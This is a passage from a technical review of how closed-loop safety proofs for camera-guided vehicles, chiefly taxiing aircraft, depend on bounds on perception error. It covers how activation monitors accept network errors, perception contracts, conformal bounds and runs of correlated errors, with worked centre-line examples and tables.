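Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The detector had trained on clear images, so one might expect an activation monitor to do well here. The table shows the strongest version of four corruptions and the medium version of frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. All figures are shares of all images.

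| Corruption | Read wrongly | Errors flagged by activations | Errors flagged by image statistics | Correct readings rejected by image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 20.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Defocus blur, strongest | 61.6% | 13.0% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 8.0% | 28.1% | 66.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 4.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

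Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, produced the worst result. The activation monitor flagged only 4.7 of 81.6 percentage points of error, or about 6%. It rejected 13.2% of these heavily corrupted images in total, slightly more than the 10.6% it rejected without corruption. This is strong evidence that an activation monitor will not always flag inputs that differ greatly from the training data.

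The monitor also rejected 46% of the noisy images that the detector read correctly, but only 6% of those it read incorrectly. Empty detection lists would explain this reversal. If the noise usually prevented the detector from finding anything, most of the errors left the monitor with nothing to check, while the activations behind the few remaining detections were often unfamiliar. In that case, a rule for empty lists would remove much of the problem.

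The choice of layer may also matter. Dario and colleagues monitored only the last layer of one small detector. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from early and middle layers, and adding a later layer made the results worse. Keser and Knoll found that the most useful stage varied with the data: for Faster R-CNN, their monitor gave the most weight to the second of four stages on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. An activation monitor on an earlier layer might catch more errors on the same runway images, though the results could change again with real camera images.

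The image-statistics monitor caught every error under the strongest noise because it rejected every image. It does not measure whether the detector still works. In the strongest fog, the detector read 70.7% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected almost all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare, and recommend checking the image first and using the activation monitor on whatever passes. Both checks performed poorly under medium frosted blur. Even combined, they accepted errors on 27.5% of the images, more than the detector's entire error rate on uncorrupted images.

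## What closed-loop safety proofs assume about perception error

The activation monitor in the runway study accepted about four in five errors. How much these errors matter depends on what the closed-loop safety proof assumes about the perception network.

### Why proofs leave out the camera

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write one step of a camera-guided vehicle as a chain of functions:

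*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *g*(*h*(*s*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *w*))))

The vehicle's state *x*<sub>t</sub> includes its position and heading, and *w* stands for conditions such as lighting and road surface. The function *s* turns both into a camera image, the network *h* turns the image into an estimate, the controller *g* turns the estimate into a command, and the physics *f* gives the next state.

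Engineers can write down *f*, *g* and even *h*, which is a long but fixed calculation. They have no usable formula for *s*, because it would have to give the exact image for every combination of position, lighting, weather and paint wear. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know all the conditions that matter, that conditions may change during a run, and that nobody knows precisely how they affect the image. They conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about *s*.

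A proof about the network alone would not help much, because it would need a statement of the right output for every image. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) note in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that no formal specification tells us which images belong to which ground truth. They therefore use formal methods to prove that the vehicle is safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated limit, and testing to check whether the network's errors stay within it.

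The proof therefore shows only that if the perception error is at most ε at every step, the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit. The reasoning is sound, but the driver may still speed if the speedometer is sometimes off by 10.

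### A proof for the centre line

Let *x* be an aircraft's offset from the centre line in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. The network's estimate is *x* + *e*, where *e* is the perception error. At each step the controller moves the aircraft back by a fraction *k* of the estimated offset, with 0 < *k* ≤ 1. The new offset is

*x*′ = *x* − *k*(*x* + *e*) = (1 − *k*)*x* − *ke*

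Now suppose that |*e*| ≤ ε. Then

|*x*′| ≤ (1 − *k*)|*x*| + *k*|*e*| ≤ (1 − *k*)|*x*| + *k*ε ≤ max(|*x*|, ε)

The last inequality holds because 1 − *k* and *k* add up to 1, so the expression before it is a weighted average of |*x*| and ε, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Let ε be 1 metre and let the aircraft start within 8 metres of the line. After one step, its offset is at most max(8, 1) = 8 metres. The same argument applies to every later step, so the aircraft always stays within 8 metres of the line. This range of offsets is called an invariant, which is a set of states that a system cannot leave. The proof does not use any images, weights or activations.

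For example, suppose that *k* = 0.25, that the aircraft starts 8 metres to the right and that every estimate is 1 metre too low. The offset falls to 6.25 metres, then to 4.94, and after ten steps to 1.39. It approaches 1 metre but never falls below that, because at 1 metre the estimate is zero and the controller stops correcting.

Staying within 8 metres does not require such a small error here, since the inequality gives the same invariant for any ε up to 8. The tighter bound also brings the aircraft close to the line. A real aircraft tolerates less error than this equation implies, because it has to turn and cannot slide sideways. After a bad estimate, it keeps rolling in the wrong direction until the controller turns it back.

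Proofs for more realistic vehicles therefore include heading and speed, and usually rely on reachability analysis. Software starts with the set of all possible starting states and calculates, for each step, a set containing every state the vehicle could reach under any permitted error. In the example, the range from −8 to 8 metres shrinks to −6.25 to 6.25 after one step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps calculated. The sets usually also include some states the vehicle cannot reach, so a failed proof does not show that the vehicle is unsafe.

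The condition applies to every step. A single error above ε puts the run outside the proof, whatever the aircraft does next.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the single number ε with a set *M*(*x*) of allowed estimates for each true state *x*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a compact definition. For a set *R* of safe states and a range of environmental conditions, the contract must satisfy two requirements:

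- *Conformance:* in every state *x* in *R*, and under every condition in the range, the network's estimate is in *M*(*x*).
- *Correctness:* from every state *x* in *R*, every estimate in *M*(*x*) leads to a next state that is also in *R*.

On the centre line, *R* is the range from −8 to 8 metres and *M*(*x*) runs from *x* − 1 to *x* + 1. The algebra above proves correctness. It cannot establish conformance, which is the claim that the network is never off by more than a metre under the chosen conditions. Enlarging *M*(*x*) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Any network conforms to a contract that allows every estimate, but nothing useful can be proved from that contract.

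The contracts of Astorga and colleagues allow different errors in different states because the tolerable error depends on the vehicle's position and heading. In the centre-line equation with *k* = 0.25, an estimate *z* keeps the aircraft within 8 metres of the line if |*x* − 0.25*z*| ≤ 8. When the aircraft is on the line, any estimate from −32 to 32 metres satisfies this. When it is 8 metres to the right, the allowed range is 0 to 64 metres. The estimate can then be far too high, but it must not place the aircraft to the left of the line, because the controller would steer it further to the right.

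Hsieh and colleagues built their contracts for a lane-keeping car and for a robot that drives between rows of corn. They centred each set of allowed estimates on a fit to the network's estimates, then made the set as large as safety allowed. A program-checking tool confirmed correctness for every estimate in the sets, including the worst case. To measure conformance, they ran the network on simulated images and counted how many of its estimates fell inside the sets. More than 90% did under some conditions, but the contracts matched the network poorly in parts of the state space.

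Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, worked in the other direction for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They sampled positions and lighting conditions at random and chose sets large enough to contain a target share of the estimates. If a share *p̂* of *n* samples is inside, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the true share *p*:

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

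This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, *n* must be about 34,500, and the team used 40,000. The inequality requires a contract that does not depend on the samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to them. With so many samples, violating this requirement probably makes little difference.

The aircraft began its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. Whenever the reachable sets extended beyond the approach corridor, the algorithm removed lighting conditions with large errors, divided the starting positions more finely and tried again. After 12 rounds it found a contract that was correct and contained 92.4% of the samples. Some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal brightness, but sun glare hid the runway's features. When the team simulated ten landings under excluded conditions, eight violated the safety requirement.

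However, the proof holds only if every estimate conforms to the contract. In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, about 410 of 30,000 estimates were outside the contract, or almost 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, but one left the calculated reachable sets, which would have been impossible if every estimate had conformed.

Most runs can contain a violation even when almost every estimate conforms. If 99.9% of estimates conformed and violations occurred independently, a run of 1,000 estimates would be free of violations only 37% of the time. Real errors tend to come in sequences, which would leave more runs free of violations, but the percentage of conforming estimates does not determine how many. Calculating the probability that a whole run conforms requires either a probabilistic model of the network's mistakes or data on whole runs. The percentage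 for single estimates also applies only to the sampled mixture of positions and lighting, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), extends the method from staying safe to converging on a planned path. Correctness requires a measure of distance from the target, called a Lyapunov function, to decrease for every allowed estimate. In the centre-line example, |*x*| decreases in this way whenever the aircraft is more than 1 metre off the line. The team applied the method to a landing aircraft that had to come within 3.6 metres of its planned path, using simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied light and snow. They again assessed conformance statistically, from samples.

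### From the estimate back to the true state

An aircraft does not know its true offset while taxiing, so it cannot look up *M*(*x*). An inverse perception contract starts from the estimate and gives a set of possible true states. If the network is never off by more than 1 metre, an estimate of 3 metres means the true offset is between 2 and 4 metres. If the network sometimes returns zero when the aircraft is 4 metres off the line, the set for an estimate of zero has to include 4 metres, however familiar the activations are.

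*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a neural network to output an ellipsoid that is likely to contain the true position. The training objective favours ellipsoids that contain the true position and penalises large ones. In the test, a small drone had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's true position, which fell outside the ellipsoid in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The drone landed safely only when it used the contract.

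The guarantee is statistical and applies to new samples from the same distribution as the training data. Its error limit includes a term that grows with the number of parameters in the learned contract, so the limit may be too loose to be useful for a large network. The test result is better evidence, although the drone's position estimates came from conventional software that detects a printed marker, not a perception network.

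Miao and colleagues used inverse sets to correct a simulated cruise control in which neural networks estimated the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. Their controller acts on the riskiest state in the set instead of on the estimate. The original system violated the safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented this in 33 of them and increased completion time by an average of 2.8%. The team attributes the remaining failures to imperfect conformance, since sets learned from data, as theirs were, can leave out the true state.

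### Bounds from conformal prediction

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that worst-case limits on perception error may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. Conformal prediction instead gives a limit that holds with a chosen probability. In its simplest form for whole runs, the calibration works as follows:

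1. Record *N* runs in which the ground truth is known, and note the largest perception error in each.
2. Sort these *N* values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability α and take the value at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This value is the error bound.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest value. The guarantee for a new run is

P(largest error in the new run ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − α

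The argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering the runs doesn't change their joint distribution. The new value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but with fewer than 19 calibration runs it can't give a finite bound at the 95% level.

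Calibrating on whole runs allows errors within a run to depend on one another. Engineers could instead calibrate each of 90 time steps separately and divide the 5% among them, but they would need at least 1,799 runs for a finite bound, and the bounds would be loose. Exchangeability fails if the new runs differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because of new weather or another airport. A new controller can also break it, because the controller affects where the camera takes its images. The 95% is an average over runs, so most of the failures could come from one range of starting positions.

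A single bound for all states has to cover the states where the network performs worst. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and calibrate a bound for each, using the largest error from each run in that region. If the bound for region *i* may fail with probability α<sub>i</sub>, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of the α<sub>i</sub>. They set this sum to 5% and use the bounds in a worst-case reachability analysis, so the reachable sets contain the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

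Their test case was the mountain car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A network estimated its position, between −1.2 and 0.6, from an image, and the controller received the true velocity. The team simulated 4,000 runs, half for calibration and half for testing. With one bound for all states, the widest reachable set was 0.939 wide, more than half the track. Bounds that varied with time reduced this to 0.225, and seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115.

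*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and added a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser measurements to take a corner. The table compares bounds that vary with time and bounds that vary by region, all calibrated for 95%. For each system, it shows the time-based version with the smallest total set size.

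| System | Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | By time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Mountain car | Seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Racing car | By time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |
| Racing car | Nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |

Using the regions made the mountain car's sets about a fifth smaller, but verification took five times as long. For the racing car, the total area hardly changed, but the guaranteed distance between the car and the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. The shares just below 95% do not contradict the guarantee, since the result of a 2,000-run test easily varies by half a percentage point or more.

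In both studies, the mountain car's network was trained on images of varying contrast and then used on blurred ones. Geng and colleagues present this as a test under distribution shift. The shift is between training and calibration, because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The result therefore shows that calibration can account for a network working outside its training conditions, but not that the bound still holds if conditions change after calibration.

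Conformal bounds of this kind cover every estimate in a run, whether or not an activation monitor would accept it. Calibrating on accepted estimates alone would give a different bound. A large error on a familiar image raises the bound only if it occurs in enough of the calibration runs. An error that occurs in one run in a thousand may have no effect on a 95% bound.

### Learned models of the camera

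Another approach includes the camera in the proof. Engineers train a generative network to produce an image for each state, which gives them a formula for *s*. A verifier can then bound the controller's commands over all the images the network can produce. The resulting guarantee covers the worst case for the model. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) say in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

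Earlier studies generated images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take a list of random numbers as input. These numbers have no direct physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them does not correspond to any clear range of weather or light. Akinwande and colleagues trained a model that varies its images through a few physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a definite range of conditions. In studies of taxiing and emergency braking, their model reproduced unseen simulator images better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

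For emergency braking, the team divided the starting states into cells and tried either to prove each cell safe or to find a run that failed. They settled every cell with an existing GAN for greyscale images, whereas an earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. They settled more than 80% with their own model for colour images. The settled cells include those they found to be unsafe. For taxiing, they measured only how closely the images matched.

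A close match between modelled and real images is indirect evidence, though. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) warn that pixel differences can be misleading, because a model that puts a disturbance one pixel away from its true place may still cause the same behaviour. They recommend comparing the estimates or steering commands produced by modelled and real measurements. The opposite problem is more dangerous, because a model could match almost every pixel of a runway but leave out the faint side marking that the network mistakes for the centre line. The proof would then omit the image that causes the error, even though it covers every image the model can produce.

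## What an accepted error does to the proof

The proofs in the previous section require every estimate to stay within a limit, and real networks sometimes exceed it. An activation monitor looks like a solution, because the machine can stop when the network becomes unreliable and rely on the proof the rest of the time. The combined safety argument has three premises:

1. If the perception error is at most ε at every step, the vehicle stays safe.
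2. If the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe.
3. If the monitor accepts a reading, the perception error is at most ε.

At every step, the monitor either raises an alarm or accepts the reading. After an alarm, premise 2 applies. After an acceptance, premise 3 implies that the error is small, as premise 1 requires. If all three premises are true, the vehicle is always safe.

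### The premise that activation monitors do not establish

Engineers can prove premise 1, as the centre-line example showed. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this kind of reasoning as a rule with two conditions:

⟨*A*, *M*<sub>1</sub>, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*<sub>2</sub>, *A*⟩ together imply ⟨true, *M*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *M*<sub>2</sub>, *P*⟩

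Here *M*<sub>1</sub> is the controller and the aircraft, *M*<sub>2</sub> is the camera and the network, *P* is the safety property and *A* is an assumption about the estimates. The first condition means that the controller and aircraft satisfy *P* whenever *A* holds. The second means that the camera and network always satisfy *A*. For a taxiing aircraft, the team's algorithm found the weakest assumption that makes the first condition true. The team considers a formal check of the second condition infeasible and attempts to replace it with a monitor in premises 2 and 3.

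Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a monitor that does not need premise 3. It uses only the sequence of estimates, and permits a sequence only if the resulting commands keep the aircraft safe wherever it really is. The guarantee is valid but restrictive. In their model, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run got longer.

An activation monitor offers a different guarantee. Let *Acc* be the set of inputs that it accepts, and let *D*<sub>ε</sub> be the set of inputs on which the network's error is at most ε. Premise 3 is then

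*Acc* ⊆ *D*<sub>ε</sub>

Pattern and box monitors guarantee only that *Acc* contains the images used to build them. A stronger result holds for boxes that have converged, where every alarm indicates an error. The monitor then accepts all good readings (*D*<sub>ε</sub> ⊆ *Acc*), but the safety argument needs the reverse, that all accepted readings are good. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that detectors for unfamiliar inputs do not guarantee correct predictions on any set of inputs. Premise 3 could still be true of a particular monitor, but it was clearly false in the runway study, where the activation monitor accepted most errors.

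An accepted error greater than ε leaves the theorem in premise 1 valid but makes its condition false, so the theorem no longer implies anything about where the vehicle will go. Premise 2 does not help, because the monitor has raised no alarm. An engineer who checked the records afterwards would find a valid proof and no alarm, the same as after a run without errors.

### One bad estimate and eight in a row

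In the centre-line example, each step changes the aircraft's offset from *x* to (1 − *k*)*x* − *ke*, where *e* is the perception error. Let *k* be 0.2, and let the aircraft start on the line. The proof guarantees that it stays within 8 metres of the line for any error bound ε up to 8 metres. Now suppose the network returns 10 metres instead of zero and the monitor accepts the reading. The controller moves the aircraft 2 metres to the left. If the next estimates are correct, the offset shrinks to 1.6 metres, then 1.28, and is below 1 metre after four steps. The error exceeded the proof's bound for one step, but the aircraft stayed well within 8 metres of the line.

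If the same error lasts for *n* steps, the aircraft ends up 10(1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>) metres to the left. The table shows its offset over eight steps, with negative values to the left of the line.

| Picture | True offset (m) | Estimate (m) | Offset after steering (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 8.0 | −3.6 |
| 3 | −3.6 | 6.4 | −4.9 |
| 4 | −4.9 | 5.1 | −5.9 |
| 5 | −5.9 | 4.1 | −6.7 |
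| 6 | −6.7 | 3.3 | −7.4 |
| 7 | −7.4 | 2.6 | −7.9 |
| 8 | −7.9 | 2.1 | −8.3 |

After the eighth picture the aircraft is outside the limit, and if the monitor accepted all eight readings there has been no alarm.

The estimates fall smoothly from 10 metres to 2.1, as a perfect network's would if the aircraft had started 10 metres to the right of the centre line and was returning to it. A check for sudden jumps could catch the error in the first picture, where the estimate jumps from zero to 10, but the later estimates are consistent with each other and with the steering. An aircraft that mistakes another marking for the centre line behaves in the same way, steering towards that marking as if it were the centre line.

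Accepted errors can also undermine premise 2. Engineers design a fallback for the states where they expect an alarm. If the monitor accepts seven of these readings and rejects the eighth, the fallback begins with the aircraft only 10 centimetres from the limit. A real aircraft would still be rolling outwards at that point.

How the errors are arranged matters more here than how often they occur. If the 10-metre error affected every second picture, the aircraft would still stay within 5.6 metres of the line, because each correct reading would undo part of the deviation.

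### Independent errors and lasting causes

Suppose 1% of pictures carry an accepted error of this size. If errors occur independently, the probability that a given picture starts a run of eight is 0.01<sup>8</sup>, or 10<sup>−16</sup>. At ten pictures a second, such a run would occur on average once in about 30 million years of taxiing.

Errors with a common cause, by contrast, can occur in runs. If each cause spoils exactly eight consecutive pictures, and 1% of pictures are wrong, then one picture in 800 begins a run, which makes 45 runs an hour. As the causes last longer, almost every wrong picture is followed by at least seven more, so the probability that a given picture begins eight wrong ones in a row approaches 1%. It cannot be higher, because the first of the eight must itself be wrong.

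A simple model covers the cases in between. If *p* is the share of wrong pictures and *q* is the probability that an error follows an error, then a given picture and the next seven are all wrong with probability *pq*<sup>7</sup>. The table uses *p* = 1%.

| Probability that an error follows an error | Average length of a run | Probability of eight in a row from a given picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1.01 pictures | 10<sup>−16</sup> |
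| 50% | 2 pictures | 0.008% |
| 90% | 10 pictures | 0.48% |
| 99% | 100 pictures | 0.93% |

A test that counts wrong pictures cannot distinguish these rows. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses this in a template for arguing that a car's perception is safe. It defines hazards as sequences of misperceptions and links the probability of a sequence to the error rate for single frames, separately for each external condition. In its example, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. The paper treats these errors as independent if rain or snow causes them, but as dependent if the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface does, because the same surface is there in every frame.

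Some probabilistic proofs rely on assumptions that can leave out errors that persist across images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu and colleagues, treats the test images as independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) allows operating conditions to change during a run, but assumes that the current condition and the vehicle's state fully determine the distribution of estimates. The calculated probability would leave out the effect of a patch of glare lasting several images unless it were one of the listed conditions. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which bounds the effect of missed detections on a robot's safety, identifies correlation between observations as the main technical difficulty.

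### How long errors last on video

Published measurements show both flickering errors and lasting ones. In *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018), the detector YOLO processed images taken one second apart by fixed cameras. While two cars stood in a New York alley for about 20 seconds, YOLO occasionally reported only one. At a café with one person in view, it reported zero, one or two people within 12 seconds. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues collected 3,139 sets of nearly identical images from video. The median accuracy drop for classifiers was 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. These drops show that errors do not always persist, because small differences between images would not matter if a classifier were always right or wrong on a whole set.

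Other errors last as long as their cause. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a group of people walking into a dark part of a camera's view, where the system undercounted them much more often. *Following the Flow* (2026) measured the longest run of consecutive misses for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. Existing detectors mostly missed the object between short periods of success.

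In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), a camera system's warnings of road works began too early or too late by a median of 39 frames, or 1.3 seconds. The mean was 81 frames because a few warnings were very badly timed. A late warning leaves the system in the wrong state for the whole delay. Some of the timing error comes from the labels, since people disagree about where a work zone begins.

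Engineers have long included this kind of memory in sensor simulations. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explicitly models how errors develop over time. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that calculate each error from the previous one and reproduce correlations over long periods.

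Geng and colleagues observe that the size of a perception error often depends more on the vehicle's state than on time. Errors are therefore likely to persist in a closed loop. If the network misreads a particular stretch of runway, the errors continue until the aircraft has passed it, and a slow aircraft takes more pictures there.

How long a run of errors must be to matter depends on the vehicle. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an object detection error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames span about half a second, which the paper uses as the critical reaction time. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) removed the vehicle ahead from a simulated car's list of detected objects. When that vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds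 on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs, but it never crashed without the error. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Because the errors were imposed, the result shows how little time a controller may have, but not how often a network fails to detect a vehicle for that long.

These studies show that errors can persist, but none of them used an activation monitor, so they did not measure how long a run of *accepted* errors lasts. A safety argument would need that measurement.

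### Why the network and the monitor fail together

Adding a second check is most valuable when it fails independently of the first. Suppose that a network is wrong on 1% of images, and that tests with strange images show that the monitor misses 1% of those. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only one image in 10,000 carries an accepted error. The correct calculation is

P(error and acceptance) = P(error) × P(acceptance | error)

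and the last factor is the monitor's miss rate on the network's own errors. If it is 80%, roughly as in the runway study, 80 images in 10,000 carry an accepted error.

The two probabilities are linked because an activation monitor reads features that the network has computed. If an early layer responds to a side marking in the same way as to a centre line, the later layers calculate the wrong position from that response, and the monitor compares the same response with its records. Training a monitor on known errors does not make it independent of the network. For example, the monitor that Keser and Knoll built to predict missed objects also reads the detector's activations.

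The dependence also extends over time. If a monitor catches 20% of errors and its verdicts on eight successive errors are independent, it accepts all eight with a probability of only 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 17%, so even this weak monitor would usually raise an alarm before the aircraft left the taxiway. But successive pictures look alike and produce similar activations. If the monitor gives all eight the same verdict, the probability of no alarm is 80%. The real probability is probably between 17% and 80%, because small changes between pictures can push a neuron past a limit, which also caused the false alarms on Cheng's race track.

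A monitor that measures position with a separate sensor, such as GPS, does not share the network's features. A second network that uses the same camera is only partly independent, because a misleading scene may cause errors in both.

### Closed-loop failures found in simulation

Researchers have found runs of errors that carry a simulated vehicle into danger under ordinary conditions. Chakraborty and Bansal, who discovered the side-marking failure, searched for them with a backward reachable tube. This is the set of all starting states from which the vehicle eventually becomes unsafe. They rendered the camera image at about a million combinations of position and heading, recorded the command that the network's estimate produced in each, and calculated

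*V*(*x*) = min<sub>τ</sub> *l*(ζ<sub>*x*</sub>(τ))

where ζ<sub>*x*</sub>(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ if it starts at *x*, and *l* is its distance from the edge of the runway, negative outside. If *V*(*x*) is zero or less, the aircraft reaches the edge at some point. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every starting state would have taken an estimated 67 days.

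The team repeated the calculation with a perfect network to separate failures caused by perception from those that no estimate could have prevented. The real network added many unsafe starting states near the edges of the runway, particularly when the aircraft faced away from the centre line and the camera saw little of the runway. More of these states were on the right, because the camera is on the right wing and has a worse view of the line from that side. The side marking enlarged the unsafe set further. When the team gradually brightened only the marking in a night-time image, the error in the estimated position grew. At night, the aircraft still left the runway from other positions where the camera had a poor view of the centre line.

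Their second case was a wheeled robot that crosses an office using a colour camera. The robot had its exact position, and a network chose the next point to drive towards. The robot hit a table corner and chair legs, and headed for gaps narrower than its body. It also drove into one wall as if it were open floor. After the team changed the wall's colour in the image, the network chose a sensible point. The robot also hit a glass door, apparently because the floor was visible through it. Chakraborty and Bansal did not test a runtime monitor on any of these failures.

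Chakraborty and colleagues later tested several monitors on the taxiing network, across five runways, three times of day and two levels of cloud. One was an ensemble of five copies of the network, trained from different starting weights, that raised an alarm when their estimates disagreed. It missed some unsafe states because all five copies agreed on a wrong estimate, and it raised false alarms in some harmless states near the centre. Another method, SCOD, measures how much an image's effect on the network's weights would differ from that of the training images. It did better but missed many failures on the left side of the runway.

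The most successful monitor was a separate image classifier, trained on images that the reachability analysis had labelled by whether they led to failure. In evening scenes, which were absent from its training, it flagged an average of 99.2% of failure images, but false alarms lowered its accuracy across all images to 89.8%. It still had gaps. For example, its training images did not include the yellow lines that confused the taxiing network on one runway.

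Even with this monitor, premise 2 did not hold everywhere. The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. At the system's 25 images a second, stopping from 5 metres per second takes 500 flagged images, or 20 seconds, during which the aircraft travels about 50 metres. The unsafe set shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states examined. Some of the remaining unsafe states are so close to the edge that steering could not have saved the aircraft.

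The comparison did not include a monitor of activation patterns or ranges, so it is unknown whether one would have accepted the side marking. The ensemble's result is a reason for caution, because its five networks were trained for the same task and made the same mistakes even though they did not share weights.

### Errors that do no harm

There is good evidence that most misperceptions have no consequences, so one could object that the safety argument requires too much. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors in two driving datasets by the braking or steering needed to avoid a missed object, or by the speed lost in reacting to one that did not exist. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose. They recommend the scores for finding important failures, but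 say that the scores do not replace closed-loop safety validation.

The assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues generated also allow some wrong estimates. Their simplest model has three ranges of position and three of heading, so there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine, including one that wrongly places it near the line, are safe because they make the controller steer left. The other six are unsafe because they make it steer straight or right.

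Feedback also corrects brief errors, as it did after the single 10-metre mistake. For the centre-line aircraft, we can say exactly when this is enough. Suppose that it starts at offset *x*<sub>0</sub> and that an error of size *E* pushes it further to the same side for *n* steps. It stays within the limit if

(1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup> |*x*<sub>0</sub>| + (1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>) *E* ≤ 8

With *k* = 0.2 and an error of 10 metres, an aircraft on the line tolerates seven wrong pictures in a row. If it is already 4 metres to one side, it tolerates only four. After seven wrong pictures, the aircraft needs at least 13 correct ones before it can tolerate another seven.

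The reply therefore holds if large errors are brief and separated by correct readings, and the vehicle has room to spare when they begin. It fails if the aircraft is near the edge of the runway or the cause of the error stays in view. The size of the error in a single image does not reliably predict whether the aircraft will stay safe. Chakraborty and colleagues found starting states where the estimate was far off but the aircraft taxied safely, and others where the initial error was small but the aircraft still left the runway. A tolerance set for single images would have classified the first reading in the latter states as good.

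Engineers could use this to weaken premise 1. Instead of requiring every error to be at most ε, a proof could allow a limited number of larger errors in a row if enough correct readings follow. More networks would meet that condition, but premise 3 would then have to limit how long accepted errors last, and a familiar activation pattern does not guarantee such a limit.

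## Methods that tie acceptance to a limit on error

The safety argument in the previous section needs evidence that accepted readings are accurate enough. Engineers can look for this evidence by counting the errors among accepted readings, checking how the network's outputs change over time, or comparing those outputs with another sensor's readings.

### Rules mined from the network's own mistakes

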